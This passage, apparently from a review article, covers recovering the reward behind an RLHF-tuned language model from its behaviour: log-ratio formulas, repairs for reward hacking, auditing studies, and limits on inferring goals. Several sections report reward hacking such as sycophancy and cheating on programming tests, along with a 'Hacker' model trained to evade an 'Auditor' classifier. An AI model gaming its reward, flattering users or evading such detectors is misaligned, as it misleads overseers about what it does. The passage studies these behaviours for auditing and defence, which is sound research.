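The flagged features split the recovered reward into a hacking part and a clean part. Beigi and colleagues propose four ways of using this split to train the after model further:

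- Method A trains the after model on the clean part alone, with a KL penalty for moving away from where it started.
- Method B also subtracts the hacking part, multiplied by a number $\eta$.
- Method C maximises the clean part while holding the hacking part below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level, with a penalty that adjusts itself.
- Method D samples 16 responses per prompt, keeps the one that scores best under Method B's reward if it shows little hacking, and fine-tunes the model on these responses without reinforcement learning.

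The main results compare these repairs with ordinary PPO and with existing defences. InfoRM is a reward model designed to discard irrelevant information.

| Training | True reward, synthetic task | Flawed minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
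| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Method B reduces refusals of benign prompts from 23.4% to 8.2% without weakening refusals of harmful ones. This is the paper's most useful practical result, because a model can easily refuse less by becoming less careful. Method D has the highest win rate at equal length, although the paper ranks it last and highlights Method C's 68.5% as the best. Method D also takes 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

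The algebra of the log-ratio helps to explain why Method B beats Method A. Assume that the recovered reward equals the log-ratio and that the repair reaches its optimum. With a KL weight of $\beta$, Method B produces a model proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{before}}\; e^{(1 + 1/\beta)\, R_{\text{clean}}}\; e^{(1 - \eta/\beta)\, R_{\text{hack}}}.$$

Method A is the case $\eta = 0$, which leaves the hacking part at full strength. Suppose a padded answer and a plain one have the same clean reward, and RLHF tripled the odds of the padded one. After Method A, those odds are still three times what they were before RLHF. The method reduces hacking only where hacked responses also have a lower clean reward. Method B cancels the hacking part exactly when $\eta$ equals $\beta$. With a larger $\eta$, the repaired model avoids the flagged features more than the before model did. A simpler repair, which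 the team didn't test, would train the before model on the clean part with a KL weight of 1. This would remove the hacking part and leave everything else as RLHF made it.

The repairs have one advantage in this comparison, because they use labelled examples of each kind of hacking and the general defences don't. Beigi and colleagues also claim that the repaired models stay within 3% of the original's capabilities. They report scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which test general knowledge and mathematics, for the models from the retraining test, but give no equivalent scores for the repaired models.

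Recovering the reward requires only text from the two models, but every repair changes the after model's parameters, so an outside auditor could report a suspicious feature but would have to leave the repair to the developer. A developer still has the training reward and could decompose it without recovering it first, as Song and colleagues do.

### Hacks that nobody has labelled

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to kinds of hacking that someone has already noticed, because it needs labelled examples. Their definition of hacking also makes these examples hard for an outsider to collect, because it requires a high training reward, which the outsider can't see.

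Public collections could reduce the work. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked version of it, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The pairs would also provide the good responses that the flagging rule lacks, but they would not help with patterns outside those 13.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for new exploits instead. They train one language model, the Hacker, to earn a high reward while avoiding detection by a classifier, the Auditor. A hacked response should score well for unusual reasons, so the Auditor is trained on responses that earn a higher reward than the one people preferred but differ from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred one does. The Auditor then lowers the reward of suspicious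 responses during RLHF. On Llama-3.1-8B, compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the share of sycophantic responses from 67.6% to 36.4% and cheating on programming tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. A Hacker trained only to exploit programming tests also became more sycophantic, so searching for exploits in one area may uncover problems in another.

This search needs the reward model's scores and internal activations. An outsider could run it on a recovered reward, but would then have to check each exploit against the after model's own responses, because the exploit may work only on the recovered reward. The Hacker looks for text unlike anything either model wrote, and the recovered reward was not trained on such text.

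## 2025 and 2026: models whose training reward is unknown

Beigi and colleagues could compare their recovered rewards with the originals because they had run the training themselves. An auditor of a released model usually doesn't have the original reward. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 work without that check, and some also address a different question, for instance by comparing two models when neither was trained from the other.

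### A reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked which reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although neither model descends from the other. The question grew out of an earlier experiment by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while another, built on Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, favoured variants of "Freedom". The team had also tried ranking answers by a fine-tuned language model's own probabilities, but common words such as "The" and "A"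 ranked highest.

The 2026 study measured the difference using 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and a word list from psychology that separates agency (words like "success" and "ability") from communion ("love", "friends"). On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between group averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43.

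The preference is relative, since the ten top-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, on average 3.67 versus 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0.

Developers build reward models from language models, so the team looked for the same split in the language models themselves. It appeared in the probabilities that both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns. The 2023 formula then turns the difference between the two models into a reward by treating Gemma as the model before tuning and Llama as the model after it.

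In the paper's definition, $\beta$ multiplies the reward in the exponent, so the log-ratio should be divided by $\beta$. The printed formula multiplies it by $\beta$ instead, but this doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

### Tokens that neither model would produce

Taking the log-ratio removes words that both models find equally likely, but it creates a new problem. Most of a vocabulary consists of tokens that make no sense as an answer, such as fragments of code. Both models give them minute probabilities, and the ratio of two minute numbers can be huge. An invented example with four tokens shows the effect:

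| Token | Gemma, $p$ | Llama, $q$ | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| "Hope" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Fragment of code | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

By log-ratio the code fragment is Llama's favourite answer, although Llama would produce it once in a hundred million attempts.

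To correct this, suppose that we toss a coin to choose one of the models and let it answer. A given token then appears with probability $\frac{1}{2}(p+q)$. Multiplying its log-ratio by this probability gives the token's contribution to the average log-ratio over many such answers:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

Christian and colleagues call this the mixture-weighted log-ratio. For "Freedom" it is 0.30 × 2.40, or 0.72. For the code fragment it drops to nearly zero. Swapping the two models changes every sign and reverses the ranking, which would not happen if the weight came from one model alone.

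The weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. If we trained the example's Gemma to the optimum with a $\beta$ of 1, the plain log-ratio would give exactly Llama's probabilities, 55% for "Freedom" and 10% for "Love", while the weighted score would give 13% and 41%. The weighting picks out the parts of the log-ratio that an observer would notice in the models' answers.

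The weighting can also give a strong preference a low rank. A token that rises from 0.1% to 2% has a log-ratio of 3.00 and a weighted score of 0.03, while one that rises from 30% to 40% has a log-ratio of 0.29 and a weighted score of 0.10. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would want the first token at the top of the list.

The team tested the score on a change they had made themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 prompts and answers until it answered held-out prompts of the same kind with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and tuned models. With prompts in the chat format used in training, four of the eight, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, placed all ten words in the top ten. In a different format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best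 with a version weighted by the tuned model's probabilities alone, although the main text describes it as better than every alternative. The test was also easy, because a list of the tuned model's most probable answers would probably have contained the same ten words.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

For the question about the greatest thing ever, Christian and colleagues scored all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" came first. "Love" came second to last, just above the Markdown marker for bold type. They repeated the comparison with every pairing of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and the Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was among the bottom two tokens each time. The gap mostly grew with model size, as these scores for Llama 3.2 3B show:

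| Compared with | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 |

The growth may be only weak evidence about values, because the weighting only partly limits the effect of small probabilities. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 30% of the time. The score is 0.53 if Gemma gives that answer 1% of the time and 1.20 if it does so 0.01% of the time, though the two cases differ in only about one answer in a hundred. The score would also grow if larger Gemma models simply put more probability on their most likely answer.

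Some other high-ranking tokens are probably artefacts of how the models divide words. "Wis", "Lib", "Cur" and "Har" all appear in Llama's top 15. If Llama's tokenizer splits "Wisdom" into two tokens and Gemma's keeps it whole, "Wis" will look like a preference of Llama's even when both models answer "Wisdom" equally often. "Har" may well be the start of "Harmony", a communion word.

In the same study, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical comparisons with identical settings. The gap between the two models narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. A pair of public reward models trained with a different loss still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. An auditor of an RLHF-tuned model can therefore find a preference in its reward that came from the underlying language model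 and that no labeller expressed.

### What a reward between unrelated models means

Nobody produced Llama by training Gemma, but the log-ratio of any two models yields a reward, whatever their history.

The reward between Gemma and Llama describes how the two models differ, expressed as an RLHF reward. If a developer fine-tuned Gemma on it to the optimum, the resulting model would give Llama's answers to these prompts. It shows where the two models diverge most, and the ranking of "Freedom" and "Love" is informative because the search covered every shared token instead of a list chosen in advance. But the reward is not evidence that anyone at Meta rewarded talk of freedom, because an accident of the training data would enter it in the same way as the preferences for bold type and love.

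### Fitting a theory of politeness

Another approach drops the before model and borrows the form of the reward from psychology. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020 to explain polite speech in humans. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars. The eight possible replies are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

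The theory starts with a simple speaker who wants to inform the listener and also to please them. If a reply $u$ leads a literal-minded listener to believe in the true rating $s$ with probability $P(s \mid u)$, and to expect $\mathbb{E}[V]$ stars on average, its utility is

$$\phi \log P(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}[V].$$

The value of $\phi$ ranges from 0, where only kindness counts, to 1, where only information counts. In an invented example, a cake deserves one star. Hearing "terrible" leaves the listener 80% sure that the cake deserves one star, with an expected rating of 1.2 stars. The figures are 30% and 2.2 stars for "not amazing", and 5% and 3.8 stars for "good".

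| | $\phi = 0.9$ | $\phi = 0.5$ | $\phi = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | −0.86 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| "Good" | −2.32 | 0.40 | 1.76 |

The blunt reply wins when information matters most and the white lie when kindness does. The evasive reply wins, narrowly, in between.

The full theory adds a more sophisticated speaker, who weighs three goals: informing the listener ($\omega_{\text{inf}}$), making them feel good ($\omega_{\text{soc}}$), and appearing to have a particular balance $\phi$ between the first two ($\omega_{\text{pre}}$). The probability of a reply is proportional to the exponential of $\alpha$ times its weighted utility, where $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. This is the Boltzmann form used in inverse reinforcement learning, with features taken from a theory of conversation. Murthy and colleagues ask a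 language model the multiple-choice question many times, count its replies, and use Bayesian inference to find the weights that best explain the counts.

They checked the weights by telling commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI which goal to pursue. Instructions to be informative raised $\phi$ and $\omega_{\text{inf}}$, as expected. Instructions to make the listener feel good lowered $\phi$ sharply, but $\omega_{\text{pre}}$, the weight on appearances, rose most, rather than $\omega_{\text{soc}}$. The team interprets this as a sign of sycophancy, a wish to seem kind without much weight on kindness. It could equally mean that the two weights are hard to distinguish from the replies, since a speaker who wants to please and one who wants to look pleasing often choose the same words. On held-out data the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly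 drawn weights, which are a weak baseline.

The experiment more relevant to the inverse question tracked the theory's weights through training. The team trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. Each run began with supervised training on the preferred responses, and the team then fitted the theory at regular checkpoints during preference training. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model mattered more than the data or the algorithm. In every combination, Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on appearances than Llama did. UltraFeedback, a dataset built around instruction following and honesty, led to more weight on information. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data led to more weight on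 kindness, most clearly with DPO.

All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the choice of dataset affected only their supervised stage and prompts. This may be why $\phi$ ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs but remained different across the DPO runs. Because the reward model was known, the team could also have checked the result by scoring the eight replies with ArmoRM and comparing its trade-off with the direction in which PPO moved the weights, but the paper contains no such comparison.

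A model's final weights show an auditor its habits, most of which predate the preference training. Changes between checkpoints are better evidence of the reward, but outsiders rarely have checkpoints. The weights also cover only eight replies to one kind of awkward question. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to free text and ran into technical difficulties at several points.

### A reward over eight named features

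*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026) describes a method called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). It also fixes the features of the reward, but its purpose is to train better models rather than audit finished ones. Although the title refers to humans, the demonstrations are text from other language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to act as experts.

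1. Describe every response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a fixed Gemma 3 27B evaluator, five numbers for its mix of topics, and its length.
2. Train a logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products (44 weights in all) to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses.
3. Use the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward, and train the model on it with a KL penalty.
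4. As the model changes, retrain the classifier on its recent responses and continue.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer adults and children differently, with 4,000 demonstrations and a separate classifier for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the results with the original model's responses:

| Training | Win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 79.0% |
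| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% |

Learning the weights from demonstrations worked better here than rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly. For Gemma 3 4B, however, the direct reward did better, reaching 75.9% after imitation compared with 61.8% for PARED.

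In one run, the team trained the classifier once and left it unchanged. It had learned to associate length with demonstrations, and the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With the printed weights for adults, and ignoring products with other features, that growth alone multiplies by about 11 the odds that the classifier takes a response for a demonstration. Because the features were fixed, anyone reading the 44 weights could have seen the risk beforehand. By the end, the classifier almost always ranked the model's responses above the real demonstrations, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Retraining the classifier during training kept responses near 648 tokens, even though length remained a feature. This supports the repeated rounds of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which Joselowitz and colleagues left out.

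An auditor could run the same classifier on responses from a model before and after RLHF. With 44 weights, a few thousand responses should be enough, every weight would have a name, and a quirk outside the eight numbers couldn't dominate the result. But features chosen in advance can miss what training rewarded. If RLHF had rewarded flattery, none of the eight numbers would show it directly, though it might affect the weights on other features. If flattering responses were longer, the weight on length would rise, and if the evaluator mistook flattery for helpfulness, the auditor would conclude that training rewarded helpfulness.

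PARED also gives a reason not to judge a recovered reward by how well it separates two models. In a side experiment with responses from gpt-oss-20b, the classifier for adults distinguished demonstrations from the model's text with an AUROC of 0.833. But when it was used to pick the best of 16 responses by the same model to the same prompt, its pick beat a random one in only 54.1% of comparisons, excluding ties. The paper suggests that the 16 responses were too similar.

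### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much access they require.

| Method | Access to the before model | Access to the after model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, plain or weighted | Probabilities of chosen tokens or responses | The same |
| Two-sample or contrastive classifier | Text samples | Text samples |
| Probes of Marks and colleagues | Parameters | Parameters and activations |
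| Cognitive model of Murthy and colleagues | None | Many answers to set questions |
| PARED's classifier, if used for an audit | Text samples | Text samples |
| Retraining test | Parameters, to train on | Text samples, for comparison |

For a commercial model, an outsider can usually collect text. The missing piece is the before model. An auditor might substitute some other public model, but log-ratios add up in a way that shows what goes wrong:

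$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{substitute}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{before}}}{\pi_{\text{substitute}}}.$$

The last term is the difference between the real before model and its substitute, and the auditor cannot separate it from the effect of training. Suppose a company's model answered "Freedom" 30% of the time both before and after RLHF, and the substitute does so 5% of the time. The auditor would find a log-ratio of 1.79 for a word whose probability RLHF did not change. Gemma and Llama differ enough on this question that errors of that size are realistic.

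Two successive versions of the same commercial model make a better pair. Their log-ratio describes what the update changed, which may be all the auditor wants to know, although an update can include new pretraining as well as a new reward. Text samples are enough to estimate the log-ratio for common answers. With 1,000 answers from each version, a frequency of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. An answer that one version gives once in 10,000 attempts would most likely not appear in its sample.

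Some developers of open models publish both the base model and the post-trained model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses one such pair, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-9B, and points out that the log-ratio of their probabilities provides a reward for every token without reward modelling. This holds if the post-trained model is the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty towards the base model. If post-training also included supervised stages, as it did for InstructGPT, the log-ratio also includes their effects.

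### Reasoning models and agents

Developers now train many models with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker awards points for a correct answer or working code. The main part of such a reward is known, but which other habits the training produced is not. Murthy and colleagues note that this is unclear even for behaviour nobody intended to change. One possible effect appears in their politeness experiment, where reasoning versions of commercial models had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than the versions without reasoning, meaning they leaned further towards appearing informative. Results did not differ significantly between low and medium reasoning effort. But the experiment compared different models, such as ChatGPT-4o with o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash, so reasoning was not the only difference between them.

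Reasoning also complicates the log-ratio. A model can reach the same answer through many chains of thought, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them. Nobody can compute that sum, but a classifier trained on the final answers can learn their log-ratio without it.

Agents, meaning language models that act through tools and see the results, break a simplification that has held so far. Adding a token to a text has one possible outcome, but a search engine may return something useful or something useless. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* shows, extra value terms then appear in the log-ratio and do not cancel. For a single action by an optimal agent,

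$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

with the average value of the possible next states where the text-only formula had the value of the one that follows.

Suppose an agent runs a search that is equally likely to return good or bad results, and the value of continuing is 0.8 after good results and 0.2 after bad ones. The log-ratio gives the search the same score either way, based on the average value of 0.5. If the agent then gives a correct answer worth 1 point, that answer scores 0.2 after good results and 0.8 after bad ones. Both runs earn the same reward, but their total scores differ by 0.6. An auditor therefore can't add up the step scores to get a run's reward, because the log-ratio omits the change in value that depends on which results the search happened to return.

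An ambiguity from Skalse and colleagues' analysis also returns when outcomes depend on chance. Rewarding every search produces the same agent as giving a suitably larger reward only for successful searches. If the search engine later improves, the optimal behaviour differs between the two rewards.

The agent may also be far from optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a theory for inferring rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. It includes a small experiment in which a language model solves arithmetic questions with chains of one to five tool calls. An auditor with several checkpoints from one training run could treat them as imperfect demonstrators.

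The most direct application to an agent so far has no version of the model from before tuning to compare against. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. From 3,194 moves, they inferred how much the agent valued each position, using a one-step version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the model's own activations as features. They fitted one set of values to moves the model made immediately and another to moves it made after reasoning.

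The values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The same method recovered much more from the moves of an optimal planner. This suggests that the agent's moves only partly follow from stable values, although richer features might predict them better.

In three of the failures the team describes, the agent walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. Such a move leaves the agent where it is. Because inverse reinforcement learning assumes that actions serve the agent's goals, it has to count each of these moves as evidence that the agent's goal was to stay put.

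## What a recovered reward describes

The reward recovered from an RLHF-tuned model could be the reward that training used, an objective that the model now pursues, or a compact description of how the model's behaviour changed. Researchers often move between these readings without saying so, but the readings can differ. For example, staying put may be a fair summary of the maze agent's moves into walls, but few people would call it the agent's goal, and presumably nobody ever rewarded it.

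### Three readings

Joselowitz and colleagues aim to recover "the hidden reward functions that guided the training process". The 2023 formula and the experiments on known rewards together give the best support for reading a recovered reward this way. According to the formula, if training reached the optimum under a KL penalty, the log-ratio is the training reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. In the experiments, the recovered scores sometimes agreed closely with the known reward.

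*The Alignment Auditor* goes further, claiming in its abstract to help auditors and regulators verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve". This reading is attractive because an objective should predict behaviour in untested situations, which a list of observed behaviours can't do. The paper cites work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave on unrelated ones. That is easier to explain if training changed something general in the model, such as a goal.

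Beigi and colleagues use all three readings. They want to know which objective a model has "actually internalized", and they test their answer against the training reward. But they concede that their method need not recover the exact training reward, as long as the result faithfully explains the shift in behaviour. This last reading is the easiest to defend, because the log-ratio describes the difference between two models whatever caused it.

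The readings can also conflict. If RLHF rewarded correct answers but the model learned to sound confident, a method that found the model's real objective would agree poorly with the training reward. The high correlations that Beigi and colleagues report are therefore evidence about the internalised objective only if the model internalised the training reward, which is itself in question.

### A reward for any change

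The log-ratio of two models defines a reward even if neither was trained from the other, as the comparison of Gemma and Llama showed. If both models give every response a probability above zero, the second is the optimal policy for that reward when training starts from the first.

For example, engineers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which slightly changes its answers. With the original model as the starting point, the rounded model is optimal for a reward that favours these changes, even though nobody wanted them and producing them isn't the model's goal. If we start from the rounded model instead, the original is optimal for the opposite reward.

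Finding a reward that makes the after model look optimal therefore doesn't show, by itself, what caused the change or whether the model has goals. Such a reward could be found if the change came from RLHF, imitation or an accident, even if the model had no goals.

### Three ways to recover a different reward

In an invented example, a customer writes that a parcel hasn't arrived. The model before RLHF replies with an apology, tracking instructions or a question about the order date. The reward model gives the question the highest reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Only differences in reward matter, so the table sets the reward for the apology to zero.

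| | Apology | Tracking instructions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability before RLHF | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 |
| Probability after a complete run | 0.322 | 0.570 | 0.108 |
| Probability after an unfinished run | 0.358 | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| Reward recovered from the unfinished run | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability after a faulty run | 0.361 | 0.637 | 0.002 |
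| Reward recovered from the faulty run | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The auditor can recover the reward model's scores from the complete run. In the unfinished run, training never samples the question, so the reward model never scores it during that run. If the run draws 100 replies to this prompt, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the question. Suppose training brings the other two replies to the right relative probabilities but leaves the question at 1%. The recovered reward then ranks the question below the tracking instructions, although the reward model would score it highest. Collecting more text from the after model won't correct this, because the error comes from the training run, not the auditor's measurements.

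In the faulty run, the training program treats any reply that ends in a question mark as an unfinished sentence and replaces its score with −0.10. The recovered reward matches the scores the program delivered but contradicts the reward model that the developer would show an auditor. Finding this mismatch could be useful, provided the auditor doesn't conclude that the reward model itself penalizes questions.

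Using a before model from the wrong stage can distort the recovered reward even more. Suppose the developer first fine-tuned a pretrained model on replies written by staff, who nearly always apologised, and then ran RLHF to completion. The auditor has the pretrained model but not the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model gave the three replies probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Comparing it with the after model gives recovered rewards of 0, −0.12 and −0.22, the exact reverse of the reward model's order. RLHF made the question almost 11 times as likely, but the supervised stage had already cut its probability to a thirtieth of the pretrained value, and the auditor sees only the combined effect.

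Every recovered reward in this example correctly describes the difference between the two models the auditor compared, but attributing that difference to the reward model is a mistake.

### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Even an auditor who knew the RLHF-tuned model's behaviour perfectly couldn't infer its preferences from that behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this for human preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and their argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

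They split behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ looks for pairs that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward at all can appear in such a pair, because a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$ will fit. Three pairs need no insight into the agent:

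- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Scientists often reject contrived explanations in favor of simpler ones, but that preference would not rule out the three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the pairs, so they are among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it must also specify the strength of each bias. They give the example of anchoring,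 in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. That a realistic account is longer remains their conjecture, since nobody can yet write one down and measure it.

Simplicity also can't determine whether the reward has the right sign. An agent that skilfully pursues $R$ behaves exactly like one that skilfully avoids $-R$, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Some ambiguities in classical inverse reinforcement learning shrink when we observe the agent in more environments, but this one need not.

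*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with physics, where an engineer can use either of two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. The choice between preferences does matter, because someone who tries to satisfy $R$ will do the opposite of someone who tries to satisfy $-R$. A developer who plans to train a stronger model on the recovered reward therefore has to care about the distinction, although an auditor who only wants to predict a model's text can ignore it.

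In RLHF, the reversed pair would be a training program that minimised $-r$ plus the KL penalty, which would produce the same tuned model as one that maximised $r$ minus the penalty. We can rule out the reversed version because developers write the training program and know which of the two it does. But nobody has a comparable specification of how the finished network turns objectives into text, if it has objectives. This ambiguity is therefore a much greater problem for claims about a model's objectives than for claims about how it was trained.

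### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Even a perfectly recovered training reward might not be the model's goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a model without becoming what the model aims for. The essay deals with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which use the reward to update the network's parameters so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely in similar situations.

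Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens those computations rather than a plan to seize the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He expects that training usually won't produce one.

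Turner argues that training doesn't necessarily favour agents that seek reward, because selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward selects equally for anything that accompanies it. Suppose an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings. An agent that seeks reward, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks red objects all behave identically. Training therefore doesn't favour any of them over the others, and inverse reinforcement learning applied to their behaviour can't distinguish them.

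*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* draws a related distinction between the measure of success used in training and the state that an agent tries to bring about. An agent whose training has ended still chooses actions to bring about a state, but it no longer learns from feedback based on the measure of success. This is true of a deployed language model that receives no further training, which produces text without a reward model to score it.

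The training reward can cause a change in a model without being the model's goal, so this argument doesn't undermine attempts to recover it. The argument is a prediction about what models pursue, not a demonstration. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways he hadn't analysed. Pretraining data probably includes a lot of text about reward and reinforcement learning, so later training could strengthen computations about reward that the model already has. Turner's reply about selection is also weaker when the reward doesn't match the task during training. For example, if flawed tests give full marks to a program that doesn't work, a model that aims for a high score will get more reward than one that aims for working code.

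### What narrows the choice

Researchers can make the recovered reward easier to refute by restricting its features. An unrestricted reward can fit any change. For example, a sample of 1,000 prompts with ten responses each contains 9,000 independent differences in reward, and the log-ratio matches all of them. A reward with 44 weights, the number in PARED's classifier, can't match them all for an arbitrary change, so a good fit on held-out responses supports the claim that the change has a compact description.

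A good fit with a restricted set of features doesn't show that a reward caused the change. In the parcel example, the supervised stage mainly taught the model to apologise, and a single feature for apologies would describe that change very well. Restricting the features also doesn't determine the reward's sign, because $-R$ uses the same features as $R$.

Knowing the training algorithm helps more with recovering the training reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human preferences requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about rewards and rationality that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. For a language model, the developer's records can provide much of what is missing: the checkpoint where RLHF started, the value of $\beta$, the algorithm and the amount of training. An auditor who knew that the unfinished run had never sampled the question would leave the question's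 reward undetermined instead of estimating it at 0.05.

Without such records, an auditor has to assume something about the errors in training. *The Alignment Auditor* treats the tuned model as a noisy source of preferences, so that occasional inconsistencies don't distort the inferred reward. This works for random errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that systematic errors mislead methods that expect only noise. Training makes a systematic error if it never samples a particular response, or if a bug penalises question marks.

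Auditors can also test the recovered reward on new prompts. They would fit it on, say, questions about deliveries and then use it to score several of the before model's responses to medical questions. If one response scores higher than another by $\Delta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's should be $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as large under the after model as under the before model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.2 gives a factor of 7.4. The auditors can then check this prediction against the two models' actual probabilities.

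This test is informative only for a reward fitted on other data. A log-ratio computed from the after model's probabilities on the medical questions would always pass, because it is computed from the behavior it is supposed to predict. If a fitted reward predicted correctly on unfamiliar topics, that would be good evidence that training changed something general. We still couldn't tell whether that was a goal or a broad habit, since both could produce the same predictions.

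### What each check can establish

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a known training reward | The method can recover a training reward under those conditions | Whether it works for other training runs, and whether the model pursues that reward |
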